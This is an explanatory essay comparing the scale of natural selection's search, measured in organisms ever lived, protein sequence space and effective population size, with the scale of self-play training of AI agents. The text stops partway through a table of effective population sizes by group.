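# The scale of evolution's search and the scale of self-play training

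## What is compared when self-play is set against evolution?

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits that help organisms survive and reproduce become more common over generations. It has operated on Earth for nearly four billion years, and human intelligence is among its products. Self-play trains an AI agent by having it play against copies or earlier versions of itself. An agent is a program that observes a situation, chooses an action and receives a reward. Self-play has produced programs that outplay the best humans at Go, chess and several video games.

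Evolution and self-play both run on competition, and AI researchers have often looked to one for guidance about the other. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, attribute the complexity and diversity of life to competition and co-evolution (species adapting to one another) under natural selection, and cite this as a reason to train agents against each other. If competition produced complexity in nature, a large enough contest between programs might do the same. The obvious difficulty is that evolution ran over an enormous number of organisms, while a self-play run may involve one network and its own past versions. It is hard to say how much this difference matters, partly because the two searches are not measured in the same units.

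### Natural selection as a search

*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) starts from a standard set of conditions for natural selection, which the biologist Richard Lewontin gave in 1970. Individuals in a population must differ, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents in the respects that matter. Where all of this holds, the population shifts over time towards whatever reproduces best.

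Evolution can easily be described as a search. The candidates are genomes, each the complete DNA of an organism. New candidates arise by mutation, a change in the DNA, and by recombination, which shuffles the DNA of two parents. A candidate's score is its reproductive success. *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (Hannun, 2021) gives a similar list of parts for an evolutionary algorithm, a program that imitates this process. The designer has to specify a code for candidates, a way of turning the code into a working individual, a function that scores individuals, and a rule for reproduction. Biologists often picture the search as taking place on a fitness landscape, a map on which every point is a possible genome and the height of the point is its reproductive success. Mutation moves a lineage a short way across the map, and selection tends to preserve the moves that lead uphill.

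This differs from guesswork because gains accumulate. Arthur uses an example that goes back to Richard Dawkins. A combination lock has 23 wheels, each showing a letter from A to Z, and opens on METHINKSITISLIKEAWEASEL. Someone who spins every wheel once a second until the whole phrase comes up at once should expect to wait about 10²⁵ years. If each wheel instead sticks as soon as it shows the right letter, the expected wait is about ten minutes, or 26 tries for each of 23 wheels, even if the letters have to fall into place from left to right. If they can stick in any order, Arthur's formula gives roughly a minute and a half. With b letters and L wheels, guessing takes about b^L tries and the accumulating search takes at most about b × L.

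Adding more searchers helps little when they are only guessing. N people guessing independently divide the expected wait by N, but the wait grows exponentially with the length of the phrase, so even a large N adds only a few letters to the phrase they can find. One person with a billion guesses can expect to find a phrase of about 6 letters, while a billion people with a billion guesses each can expect to find one of about 12.

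The lock is a simplification, and in places it makes evolution look easier than it is. Evolution has no target phrase; Arthur uses one to ask how long something complicated would take to arise from simple beginnings. Each wheel also sticks independently of the others, whereas an organism lives or dies as a whole, so a good mutation can be lost because it occurred alongside a bad one. Evolution's intermediate stages must also be viable. Arthur compares this to turning HEAD into TAIL one letter at a time when every step must be a word, which is much harder than when any string of letters is allowed.

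### Self-play as a search

In self-play, the candidate is a neural network's weights, the numbers (often millions of them) that determine how the network turns what it observes into an action. The score comes from playing games. The training program usually changes the weights by gradient steps. In each step, it estimates for all the weights at once whether raising or lowering each one would improve the score, and moves each a little in the better direction. The altered network then plays more games.

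*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reduces the many variants of self-play to one loop. The program keeps a population of policies, which are rules for choosing actions, here networks with particular weights. It draws opponents from that population, trains a policy against them, adds the result to the population, measures how the members perform, and uses the measurements to choose the next opponents. These populations are far smaller than biological ones. They range from one network and its latest copy to a league, which is a set of distinct current and past agents that the program keeps as opponents. The number of players in a game doesn't show how many policies are being tested. In the hide-and-seek experiment of Baker and colleagues, hiders and seekers share one set of weights, so a contest between two teams tests a single policy.

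Self-play is appealing because the opponent improves in step with the learner. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) explain why this matters with a solitary game of Go. A lone player trying to surround as much of the board as possible soon discovers that the best plan is to line the edge with stones, and then has nothing left to learn. With a second player, each player's progress changes the other's problem. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, their paper, calls the sequence of challenges that interacting agents create for one another in this way an autocurriculum. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues think life on Earth got its variety of problems in the same way, and cite the early photosynthesizers, whose oxygen made possible the many organisms that now depend on it.

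An autocurriculum need not produce progress. In rock-paper-scissors no strategy beats all the others, so players who keep adapting to each other can cycle through the same strategies indefinitely. Self-play is prone to such cycles when a network forgets how to beat opponents it used to beat. Leibo and colleagues note that successful programs therefore generally train against many varied old versions of themselves as well as the newest.

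Part of the likeness between evolution and self-play training is mathematical. In the 1970s Russell Lande gave an equation for evolving traits, Δz = G ∇ln W. The change in a population's average traits (Δz) equals the heritable variation available (G) times the slope of the logarithm of average reproductive success (W) with respect to those traits. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) calls this literal gradient ascent, and a plain gradient step does have the same form, with a step size in place of G. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives both from one general law and places methods on a spectrum according to where they get the slope. Natural selection gets it from the trend in offspring number across individuals with different traits, so it has no direction without a population. A gradient method needs only a single set of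 weights because it finds the slope by calculus, though in self-play it takes many games to average out the noise.

Self-play can also be compared to learning within a lifetime. Hannun separates what a species acquires through evolution from what an individual learns in its lifetime, and he classes reinforcement learning (training by reward, which includes self-play) as lifetime learning. On that view, a network in training is more like one animal practising than like a lineage. But neither comparison fits exactly, because a network that starts from random weights has no inheritance and must get from its games both what a species would have evolved and what an animal would have learnt.

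### The argument from competition

The reasoning that leads from evolution to self-play seldom appears in full. It goes roughly like this:

1. Competition among organisms, under natural selection, produced intelligence.
2. Self-play reproduces that competition among artificial agents.
3. Therefore enough self-play should produce intelligence.

Intelligence here means the ability to do well across a wide range of environments, not skill at one game. The researchers who come closest to this argument hedge it. Baker and colleagues say their results inspire confidence that contests could eventually teach agents an unlimited number of useful skills, if the contests are open-ended and physically realistic. Leibo and colleagues hypothesize something like the first premise, but when they ask whether autocurricula would generate enough variety on their own, they answer "perhaps not". They suspect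 that humans escaped circling through the same strategies because of their unusually long cultural memory.

The word "enough" makes the argument depend on scale. The first premise describes what competition did at nature's scale, and under the second, self-play is the same kind of process but not necessarily the same size. Someone could accept both and still expect little from any training run a laboratory could afford. To reach a conclusion about real training runs, the argument needs a further premise, either that engineers can match the amount of search evolution needed or that self-play can work with less.

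Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, spell out this step for a related argument about evolutionary algorithms. In that argument, evolution produced human intelligence, so producing it is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes. Engineers will soon have computers fast enough to recreate, on a human timescale, the cumulative optimization power that natural selection exerted in our past, so they will be able to evolve human-level intelligence in software. The premise about computers concerns only the size of the search, but the premise about hardness concerns how likely the search is to succeed. "Non-hard" means that evolution would produce human intelligence on most planets with life, rather than by a fluke on one of them.

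They contrast this with what they call the argument from problem difficulty, which takes the success of blind evolution as a sign that intelligence is not too hard to produce, but leaves open what method engineers would use. The argument from self-play falls between the two. Self-play uses competition, as evolution does, but not mutation or recombination, so neither evolution's success nor the scale of its search carries over to it directly.

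### Four measures of a search

"The size of the search" can mean at least four things, and a figure for one is often mistaken for a figure for another.

Most people who compare self-play with evolution have in mind the number of candidates tried. For evolution, this is roughly the number of organisms that have lived, excluding clones that repeat an existing genome. For self-play, it is the number of distinct weight settings that have played, which is usually far smaller than the number of games because a network plays many games between updates.

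The number of generations or updates measures how many changes could build on one another, so a billion organisms alive at the same time count as one generation. If a billion of Arthur's locks were spun once each, almost certainly none would open, while a single lock whose wheels stick when they are correct opens in ten minutes.

Information gained per trial is how much the outcome of one trial improves the choice of the next. The guesser and the accumulating searcher both spin once a second, so the difference between 10²⁵ years and ten minutes comes entirely from what carries over between spins. An organism's reproductive record provides little information, since it is a single number of offspring for an entire genome and depends a good deal on chance. The result of a game also provides little information, but a gradient step turns a batch of games into a separate adjustment for every weight.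 Hannun acknowledges the objection that lifetime learning is "smart" computation and evolution "dumb", so the two can't be compared, and replies that their time scales differ by a factor of about a billion. That factor is large, but a billionfold increase gave the guessers at the lock only six more letters.

AI researchers most often measure the amount of computation used. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2026) defines as a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on the kind of numbers that computers use for fractions. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of these operations per second. The figures vary so widely that people compare them in orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten.

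Comparing a total amount of computation with a speed gives a misleading result. The page of the LessWrong forum post *Avoid the abbreviation “FLOPs”* includes a message from an AI discussion group. Its writer put the brain at 10¹⁶ "flops" and the training of the language model GPT-3 at 10²³, and concluded that the training took ten million times more than the brain. But the brain figure is a speed and the training figure is a total. At 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, a brain would perform 10²³ FLOP in about four months.

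Evolution did no floating-point arithmetic, so any FLOP figure for it is an estimate of what imitating it would take. Shulman and Bostrom multiply the number of neurons by the computation needed to simulate one, and give the result as the speed a computer would need to finish within a year. The total FLOP is about 30 million times their figure, because a year has about 30 million seconds. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives the usual convention for AI, which counts the FLOP used to train the final version of a system and leaves out earlier failed attempts. The comparison is therefore uneven, because an estimate for all of evolution includes every lineage that died out.

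| Quantity | In evolution | In self-play | Questions it helps answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates tried | Organisms with distinct genomes | Distinct weight settings that play | How many organisms has evolution tried? How many agents does a training run contain? |
| Generations or updates | Generations in a line of descent | Gradient steps | How long did improvements have to build on one another? |
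| Information per trial | What an organism's offspring show about its genes | What a game shows about the weights | How much does selection learn from one life, and gradient training from one game? |
| Computation spent | Arithmetic needed to imitate nervous systems | FLOP used in training | Could engineers afford to repeat evolution's search? |

Effective population size is the size of an idealised population in which chance would shift gene frequencies as much as it does in the real one. It belongs with information per trial rather than with headcounts, because it determines how small an advantage can be before chance differences in survival outweigh it. Whether evolution succeeded because of its scale depends on how the first three quantities trade off against each other, so no single total can answer the question.

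The table does not account for luck. Intelligence must have evolved on any planet whose inhabitants can ask how it did, so even a perfect count for Earth might understate how much search is usually needed. The table also leaves out what the competitors compete at, and the second premise depends on that. A network can win any number of Go games without ever needing to learn anything but Go.

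## How many organisms has evolution tried?

Nearly all organisms are microbes, so counting the organisms evolution has tried mostly means counting prokaryotes, the single-celled organisms (bacteria and archaea) whose cells have no nucleus. *Prokaryotes* (Whitman, Coleman and Wiebe, 1998) estimates that 4–6 × 10³⁰ of them are alive today. The paper shows that almost all prokaryotes live in seawater, in soil, or in the sediment and rock below, and it multiplies a typical density by a volume for each habitat. The top 200 metres of the open ocean, for instance, hold about 500,000 cells per millilitre, or 3.6 × 10²⁸ in total. Other habitats, such as the guts of cattle, the surfaces of leaves and the air, add too few cells to matter. The total is uncertain mainly because most of the cells are in the subsurface, which few people have sampled. Estimates for the part under land alone range from 2.5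 × 10²⁹ to 2.5 × 10³⁰.

The number alive today is a poor guide to how many cells evolution has tried, since some populations replace themselves in days and others hardly at all. Whitman and colleagues estimated the replacement times mostly from the carbon available to feed each population:

| Habitat | Cells alive | Time to replace the population | New cells per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper ocean, cells that feed on organic matter | 3.6 × 10²⁸ | 16 days | 8.2 × 10²⁹ |
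| Ocean, photosynthesizing cells | 2.9 × 10²⁷ | 1.5 days | 7.1 × 10²⁹ |
| Ocean below 200 m | 8.2 × 10²⁸ | 300 days | 1.1 × 10²⁹ |
| Soil | 2.6 × 10²⁹ | 900 days | 1.0 × 10²⁹ |
| Subsurface | 4.9 × 10³⁰ | about 1,500 years | 3 × 10²⁷ |

The subsurface has more than 90% of the cells but produces only about 0.2% of the new ones. The first two populations in the table, which make up less than 1% of all cells, produce nearly 90%. In total, prokaryotes produce about 1.7 × 10³⁰ new cells a year. At that rate, four billion years would have yielded about 7 × 10³⁹ cells.

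They can't always have done so, and Crockford and his colleagues allowed for that in *How much life has ever existed on Earth?* They began with primary production, the carbon that organisms such as plants and algae take up from air and water to build their bodies. Oxygen isotopes in ancient salt deposits show roughly how much of this happened at different times. The total since life began is about 10²⁰ tons, around 100 times all the carbon in the Earth. Crockford's group then applied the modern ratio of primary production to living cells, much as one might estimate the number of people from the amount of food they eat, and arrived at 10³⁹ to 10⁴⁰ cells in all of history. This closely matches the cruder sum above, but the match is only mildly reassuring because both estimates depend on present-day cell counts. The computer scientist Eric Baum's older range of 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ creatures has the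 same upper end, but its lower end is less than the number of microbes born in a single year.

Animals are rare by comparison. Yampolskiy (2018), in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, quotes Shulman and Bostrom's figures of 10¹⁹ insects alive today and fewer than 10⁷ humans before farming. Nematodes, roundworms that are mostly too small to see, may number 10²⁰ to 10²². As a rough check, Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell (2015), in *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere*, estimate that there are between 4 × 10²⁵ and 1.3 × 10²⁶ animal cells, enough for at most about 10²³ worms of a thousand cells each.

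### DNA and chemistry

Landenmark and colleagues estimated the total DNA on Earth rather than the number of organisms. They multiplied cell numbers by average genome lengths and got 5.3 × 10³⁷ base pairs (the "letters" of DNA), give or take 3.6 × 10³⁷. Plants hold about two thirds of it and animals less than 1%. They counted every base pair as a unique piece of information, so a billion identical bacteria count a billion times. They argue that this is justified because even clones interact with their surroundings individually. That may be right for ecology, but in a search, a second copy of a genome provides only another measurement of its fitness.

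Landenmark and colleagues also estimated that if cells were transcribing all of this DNA at once (copying it into RNA, the first step in using a gene) at 30 letters a second, the biosphere would perform about 10³⁹ "nucleotide operations" per second, a unit they liken to FLOP/s. They accept that the true figure is probably much lower. Scharf and Witkowski (2023) calculate in *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone From the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* that the full rate would take about a thousand times the sunlight that Earth's surface absorbs, so the true figure has to be much lower.

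Lloyd and Reilly (2025), in *Natural Intelligence*, use the energy available to life to estimate how many operations it has performed. Photosynthesis captures 1–3% of the usable sunlight, or about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ watts. They define a "bio-op" as an elementary molecular change with a biological function, chiefly the making or breaking of a chemical bond. Bond energies range from a small fraction of an electron volt to a few electron volts, so the captured sunlight can power 10³³ to 10³⁵ bio-ops a second, or 10⁵⁰ to 10⁵² over four billion years. *Life's Energy and Information* cites an earlier estimate by Gorshkov, also based on photosynthesis, of 10³⁵ bits per second, with the caution that such figures depend on what counts as processing one bit.

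That caution explains most of the disagreement between Lloyd and Reilly on one side and Kurian (2025) on the other. *Computational capacity of life in relation to the universe*, Kurian's paper, gives an upper bound of 10⁶⁰ operations. Kurian relies on superradiance, in which many molecules share one photon and emit light faster together than any would alone. His group found signs of it at room temperature in the protein fibres that help give cells their shape. He assumes that each fibre can perform up to 10¹³ operations a second and that every cell with a nucleus has 100 fibres, which gives about 10⁴¹ operations a second for the whole planet. (Over the age of the Earth, his inputs multiply to nearer 10⁵⁹, a small difference on this scale.) If only the firing of neurons counts, his total drops to 10⁴⁰.

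Kurian's number is a limit on how fast the fibres could change state, whereas Lloyd and Reilly's is based on the energy organisms use for chemistry. If each of Kurian's operations used up one of the ultraviolet photons that excite the fibres, life would need some 400,000 times all the sunlight that reaches Earth. This objection would not apply to operations that recycled their energy. However, Kurian's group measured light emission, and the claim that cells compute with it is a further assumption. Lloyd and Reilly also attribute his lower bound to superradiance and his upper bound to the total mass-energy of living things, but Kurian derives the upper bound from superradiance and the lower from neurons.

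None of these operations is a FLOP. Lloyd and Reilly compare a bio-op to the switching of one transistor, and a single floating-point multiplication takes many transistors. But simulating one chemical bond in physical detail can take far more than one FLOP. The number of FLOPs needed to simulate an operation depends on which details the simulation has to preserve. Lloyd and Reilly's own figures for the human brain vary by a factor of millions depending on what is counted. Counting each neurotransmitter molecule that binds at a synapse gives about 10¹⁹ operations a second, counting the firing of neurons or synapses gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸, and counting only the information in the firing patterns gives a few times 10¹².

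Most of the chemistry isn't search, either. Lloyd and Reilly treat the 10⁵⁰ bio-ops as the experience that trained natural intelligence, and set them against the 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ bits of text used to train large language models. This compares work done with data received. A bacterium digesting sugar performs bio-ops without trying out a new genome. DNA copying is probably the closest chemical measure of search. Yampolskiy quotes Mahoney's figure of 10⁴⁸ letters copied in life's history, which assumes that every cell replicates about every twelve days. Whitman and colleagues' figure for annual cell production gives closer to 10⁴⁶, because most cells divide much less often.

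### How many changes can come at once

We can use the mutation rate to estimate which genetic changes would arise by chance alone in a total of 10⁴⁰ cells. BioNumbers, a database of biological quantities, lists an average rate of about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ mutations per base per cell division. Each base can change into any of three others, so one specified change, such as an A becoming a G at a particular position, arises in roughly 1 division in 10¹⁰.

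Suppose an improvement needs two specified changes, and neither helps without the other. The chance that both arise in the same division is about 1 in 10²⁰. For k changes the chance is about 1 in 10¹⁰ᵏ, so the search needs about 10¹⁰ᵏ divisions. Every cell comes from a division, and there have been at most about 10⁴⁰ cells, so the search can find at most about four such changes at once. Finding five would take about 10⁵⁰ divisions, at least about ten billion times as many as there have been on Earth.

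Whitman and colleagues' estimate for the oceans suggests a more productive search than the calculation above. They calculate that four simultaneous mutations should occur once every 0.4 hours in any gene shared by the microbes that feed on organic matter in the upper ocean. They use a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷ mutations per gene per replication and count a mutation anywhere in the gene, whereas the calculation above requires particular letters at particular positions. Even by their count, larger combinations quickly become rare. Five simultaneous mutations in a gene shared by all prokaryotes would take about 60 years, and six would be the most to expect in the whole history of life.

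The limit of four applies only when all the changes must arise at once, which is seldom the case in practice. If each change helps, selection can accumulate them one by one, like the wheels that stick in Arthur's lock. A change that does nothing by itself can persist by chance until the other change it needs arises, and bacteria also pick up genes from one another. The population is far larger than it needs to be to find single changes. Any specified one-letter change in a gene common to the cells that feed on organic matter in the upper ocean arises more than 10¹⁹ times a year, so most of the extra cells duplicate trials that occur in others.

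### The number of possible genes

A gene of 1,000 bases could have 4¹⁰⁰⁰ different sequences, or about 10⁶⁰². Many of them encode the same protein, so biologists more often count proteins, which are chains built from 20 types of amino acid. *Machine Learning for Protein Engineering* gives 20³⁰⁰, or about 10³⁹⁰, possible sequences for a chain of 300 amino acids, slightly shorter than a 1,000-base gene would encode. If every cell that ever lived had carried ten thousand genes never seen before, life would have tried 10⁴⁴ sequences, which is still a practically zero fraction of the possibilities.

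Dryden, Thomson and White (2008) dispute this conclusion in *How much of protein sequence space has been explored by life*, mostly by arguing that evolution had fewer distinct sequences to search. Many proteins still work with most of their amino acids swapped for similar ones. Some models of folding need only two classes of amino acid, those that attract water and those that repel it, and some need only the positions on the protein's surface. A chain of 100 amino acids has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences with 20 types but only about 10³⁰ with two. Working parts of proteins can also be as short as 50 amino acids.

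Dryden and colleagues then estimate upper and lower limits for the number of sequences tried. For the upper limit, they assume 10³⁰ bacteria with 10⁴ genes each, all unique and all replaced with new ones every year for four billion years, which gives 4 × 10⁴³. Their lower limit, 4 × 10²¹, assumes 10⁹ species with 1,000 sequences each, of which one changes per species per year. (The product seems to include changes to all 1,000; if only one changes, it is 4 × 10¹⁸.) Since the reduced spaces fall near or between these limits, they conclude that life has plausibly explored all of functional protein space. They add that a rerun of evolution would produce organisms with similar proteins.

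Dryden and colleagues list chains of 100 amino acids of three types among the spaces that their upper limit covers, but there are 3¹⁰⁰ such chains, about 5 × 10⁴⁷, which is some ten thousand times more than the limit. The limit is also deliberately too high, since no bacterium replaces all its genes every year. The argument also depends on whether a sequence in a simplified alphabet can stand in for all the real sequences it represents. Two classes of amino acid may be enough to determine a protein's general shape but not how well it does its job.

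Later work has not generally adopted Dryden and colleagues' conclusion. According to *A Strategy for Combinatorial Cavity Design in De Novo Proteins*, nature has sampled only a minuscule fraction of possible sequences, clustered around a limited number of ancestral proteins because new proteins arise as variants of old ones. The paper describes proteins designed by fixing only the pattern of water-attracting and water-repelling positions. Many of them fold well, and a few catalyse reactions. This supports Dryden and colleagues' claim that little of a sequence needs to be specified, but it also suggests that there are working proteins among the sequences evolution never tried. *The Role of AI-Driven De Novo Protein Design* also treats part of the space of protein functions as unexplored.

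Evolution searches locally, and this matters more here than the fraction of sequences it has covered. *Machine Learning for Protein Engineering* credits the biologist John Maynard Smith with observing that natural selection can work only if functional sequences have other functional sequences as neighbours. *Percolation in protein sequence space*, which accepts Dryden and colleagues' 10⁴³ as a possible maximum, similarly argues that working proteins probably form a connected network, because random search would almost never find one among 10⁴⁰⁰ sequences. A lineage moving along such a network never has to search the other sequences. Its progress depends on how many good steps are within reach, which neither 10⁴⁰ nor 10⁶⁰² measures.

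### Cells and distinct trials

Far fewer than 10⁴⁰ distinct genomes have existed. The average prokaryotic genome in Landenmark and colleagues' estimate has 3.2 million base pairs. At 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ mutations per base, about one division in 1,400 produces a mutation, and the rest copy the genome exactly. So 10⁴⁰ cells would include only about 10³⁷ new genomes, even if no mutation ever happened twice. But the same mutations recur often. A genome of this length has only about 10⁷ single-letter variants, so when a clone of 10¹² cells doubles, each variant should arise dozens of times. Gene swapping adds variety that this calculation leaves out, but probably not enough to make most cells distinct.

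A coarser count gives the same impression. *Estimate of the sequenced proportion of the global prokaryotic genome* cites a figure of 0.8 to 1.6 million types of prokaryote worldwide, counting cells as one type if their copies of a standard marker gene are at least 97% identical. That is about a thousandth of the number of species Dryden and colleagues assumed for their lower limit, and it means an average of more than 10²⁴ cells per type. Types this broad hide a lot of variation. Whitman and colleagues note that a related rule for defining prokaryotic species would put humans, orangutans and gibbons in a single species.

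The relevant numbers are smaller still for the evolution of intelligence, because most lineages never had a nervous system. By Landenmark and colleagues' figures, prokaryotes outnumber animal cells by at least 40,000 to one, and each animal counts as one candidate however many cells it has. A generous assumption of 10²² animals alive at every moment for a billion years, with ten generations a year, gives a total of 10³² animals, a hundred-millionth of the cell count. With fewer than 10⁷ humans alive at a time and 20-year generations, at most 5 × 10¹¹ people would have lived in a million years.

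Microbial evolution contributed to animals, which inherited much of their basic chemistry from single-celled ancestors. But the cells that died in the seabed had no neurons, so they were not trials of brains. Even the number of animals overstates what selection can act on, since vertebrates have an effective population size of only 10⁴ to 10⁵, according to BioNumbers.

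## Why is the effective population so much smaller than the number of organisms?

The census population size (N) of a species is the number of individuals alive at a given time. A vertebrate species can have an N in the millions but an effective population size (Ne) in the tens of thousands, because chance can strongly affect the genes of even a very large population.

The idea of effective population size, Ne, goes back to the geneticist Sewall Wright, who compared real populations with an idealised one in which the number of individuals never changes, mating is random, and every parent has the same prospects of leaving offspring. Gene frequencies still shift in the idealised population through genetic drift, because each generation inherits only a random sample of the previous generation's genes. If half the copies of a gene are of one variant, that variant's share will typically move by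 about 5 percentage points in a generation in an idealised population of 50, and by about 0.04 of a point in a population of a million. *Revisiting an Old Riddle* (Leffler, Bullaughey and colleagues, 2012) defines the Ne of a real population as the size of the idealised population that has the same rate of drift.

Drift removes a fraction 1/(2Ne) of a diploid population's genetic variation every generation. Humans and most other animals are diploid, meaning they carry two copies of each gene. Bacteria are haploid, with one copy, and lose 1/Ne.

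### Why real populations drift faster than their numbers suggest

Populations grow and shrink, and the small generations count for far more than the large ones. Because the loss in each generation is proportional to 1/N, the rule for a fluctuating population averages 1/N rather than N:

1/Ne = (1/N₁ + 1/N₂ + … + 1/Nₜ) / t

When the number of organisms, N, changes between generations, the effective population size, Ne, is the harmonic mean of N over those generations. If a population has 1,000,000 individuals for nine generations and 1,000 for one, the ordinary average is about 900,000. But the reciprocals add up to 0.001009, and ten divided by that gives an Ne of about 9,900. The one small generation causes 99% of the drift. Even if the other nine had a trillion individuals each, Ne would rise only to 10,000. A population can regrow within a few generations, but the variants it lost return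 only through new mutations.

Unequal reproduction also makes the effective population smaller. In *Quantifying the relationship between genetic diversity and population size*, Buffalo (2021) uses the approximation Ne/N ≈ 1/V, where V is the variance in reproductive success. If one adult in a thousand produces all the surviving offspring, V is about 1,000 and Ne is about a thousandth of N. The ratio can be much lower in some marine animals, whose females release huge numbers of eggs. Almost all the larvae die, and a few lucky families supply the next generation. Buffalo cites ratios of Ne to N from one in a hundred down to one in a million.

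Selection also adds to drift. A gene usually passes to offspring along with its neighbours on the chromosome, so when a beneficial mutation spreads, nearby variants spread with it and their rivals disappear. When selection removes a harmful mutation, it removes the neighbours too. Leffler and colleagues treat this effect, linked selection, as one more source of variance in reproductive success. Recombination weakens it by separating neighbours, and species from fruit flies to sparrows have less diversity in the parts of the genome where recombination is rare. Asexual organisms lack this recombination, so one spreading mutation reduces diversity across the whole genome, as Lewin and Eyre‐Walker (2026) note in *A Comparative Analysis of Long‐Term Effective Population Sizes Across Eukaryotes*.

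### How biologists estimate Ne

Biologists can't watch drift for thousands of generations, so they infer Ne from neutral diversity, the differences between genomes that have no effect on reproduction. Two copies of a gene, taken at random from a diploid population, descend from a shared ancestral copy that existed about 2Ne generations ago on average. Both lines have collected mutations since then, at a rate of μ per base per generation. The copies should therefore differ at a fraction of their bases (π) given by

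π ≈ 4 × Ne × μ

*Evolution of the Insertion-Deletion Mutation Rate Across the Tree of Life* (Sung, Ackerman and colleagues, 2016) lists a human diversity of about 0.001 and a mutation rate of 1.35 × 10⁻⁸. Dividing the diversity by four times the mutation rate gives an effective population size (Ne) of about 18,500. For haploids the factor is 2 instead of 4.

The estimate for humans is compatible with a living population of about eight billion, because genetic diversity reflects conditions over roughly the last 2Ne generations. For humans that is most of a million years, and the population has been large for only a tiny part of that time. Other methods track gene frequencies over a few generations in one place, so they measure recent, local effective population size. Lewin and Eyre‐Walker cite a median of 260 from a survey of such studies.

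The long-term estimates are rough. Lewin and Eyre‐Walker note that two ways of processing the same family's DNA can give mutation rates that differ by a factor of two, and that pooling individuals from separate subpopulations inflates diversity. If some of the supposedly neutral DNA is actually under selection, the estimate is too low. Errors of this size matter little when comparing 10⁴ with 10⁸.

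### What Ne controls

Most beneficial mutations disappear soon after they arise. A new mutation begins as one copy in one individual, which may die without offspring or happen to pass on only its other copy of the gene. In a stable population where family sizes vary by chance alone, more than a third of new mutations vanish in the first generation. The standard approximation, which J. B. S. Haldane worked out in the 1920s and Motoo Kimura later extended, gives the probability that a new mutation eventually spreads through the whole population:

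P ≈ 2s × Ne/N

Here s is the advantage of carrying one copy of the mutation, so s = 0.01 means 1% more offspring on average. If Ne equals N, a mutation with that advantage has a 2% chance of spreading to the whole population, and otherwise it disappears. If Ne is a tenth of N, the chance falls to 0.2%.

The supply of mutations depends on headcount, since a diploid population of N organisms produces a given mutation about 2Nμ times per generation. Each occurrence spreads with probability of about 2s × Ne/N, so the number of successes per generation is about 4 × Ne × μ × s, which doesn't depend on N. If the headcount doubles while Ne stays the same, the mutation arises twice as often but each occurrence is half as likely to spread.

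Mammals wait far longer than microbes for a particular beneficial mutation. If a specific change to one DNA letter raises fitness by 1%, a population with an Ne of 10,000 and the human mutation rate will produce a copy that goes on to spread about once in 550,000 generations, because only a third of the mutations at that letter produce the specified change. That is more than ten million years, longer than the time since the human and chimpanzee lineages separated. A bacterial population with an Ne of 10⁸ and the average microbial mutation rate would need about 6,500 generations, or 18 years at one division a day. Mammals therefore can't have adapted mainly by waiting for particular mutations, and must have relied on variation that was already present and on traits that many different mutations could improve.

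An advantage can also be too small for selection to matter. A mutation with no effect still has a 1/(2N) chance of taking over by luck, so a beneficial one has to do noticeably better than that. With an Ne of 10,000, Kimura's full formula shows that a mutation with an advantage of 0.1% takes over about 40 times as often as a neutral one. With an advantage of one in a million, it does so only 2% more often. The transition is gradual and happens around an advantage of 1/(2Ne), which here is 0.005%. A mutation with that advantage takes over 2.3 times as often as a neutral one, and a mutation with an equal disadvantage still takes over nearly a third as often. Harmful mutations are much more common than helpful ones, so small populations tend to accumulate slightly harmful ones.

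### The drift barrier

As a trait improves, each further refinement tends to add less fitness. Once the next refinement would add much less than 1/(2Ne), it is hardly more likely to spread than a neutral mutation, and improvement stalls. The geneticist Michael Lynch calls this limit the drift barrier. Small populations should reach it sooner and be left with cruder traits.

The mutation rate is a good trait for testing this idea. Most mutations do harm, so selection should favour more accurate copying and repair of DNA until the barrier stops it. If Lynch is right, species with a small Ne should have higher mutation rates. *Drift-barrier hypothesis and mutation-rate evolution* (2012) supports this prediction. It reports that mutation rates fall as Ne rises and as the amount of coding DNA rises, since more coding DNA means more places where a mutation can do harm.

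That evidence had a weakness because biologists calculate Ne by dividing diversity by the mutation rate. An error that makes the rate too high also makes Ne too low, so the two will seem to be related even if they aren't. Sung and colleagues, including Lynch, therefore studied a different kind of mutation, the insertion or deletion of DNA letters. Largely different enzymes repair these errors, and their rate isn't used to calculate Ne.

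For three of the species, the researchers grew about 100 separate lines of bacteria from a single colony and restarted each line from one new colony every one to three days. Because every restart kept only the descendants of a single cell, selection had little chance to remove any but the worst mutations. After roughly 6,000 to 7,000 generations, the researchers sequenced a sample of the lines and counted the accumulated mutations. They combined the results with existing data to cover seven bacteria and eight eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus). Across all 15 species, Ne accounted for 89% of the variation in the number of insertions and deletions per generation in protein-coding DNA, with both on logarithmic scales. The relationship also held after they allowed for shared ancestry.

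This is good evidence, but 15 species is a small sample, and they differ in more than Ne. A single-celled organism may divide only once per generation, whereas a human generation involves many cell divisions, which would raise the human mutation rate per generation whatever the population size. An older explanation is that copying DNA more accurately would slow cells down. Sung and colleagues reply that cells can copy more accurately without dividing much more slowly.

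The drift barrier seems to be real, but it doesn't determine every feature of a genome. In theory, small populations should be worse at removing surplus DNA and so have larger genomes. Lewin and Eyre‐Walker found a strong correlation of this kind, but it disappeared once they accounted for shared ancestry. They did find that selection removes slightly harmful mutations less effectively where Ne is small, but Ne and the mode of reproduction together explained only about a quarter of the variation between species.

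### Values for different groups

In 2003, Lynch and John Conery published ranges of effective population size for the main groups of organisms, and BioNumbers lists them. For humans, estimates from genetic diversity usually fall between 10,000 and 20,000.

| Group | Ne | Advantage at which drift begins to dominate, 1/(2Ne) |
|---|---|---|
| Prokaryotes | above 10⁸ | below 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Single-celled eukaryotes | 10⁷ to 10⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ to 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
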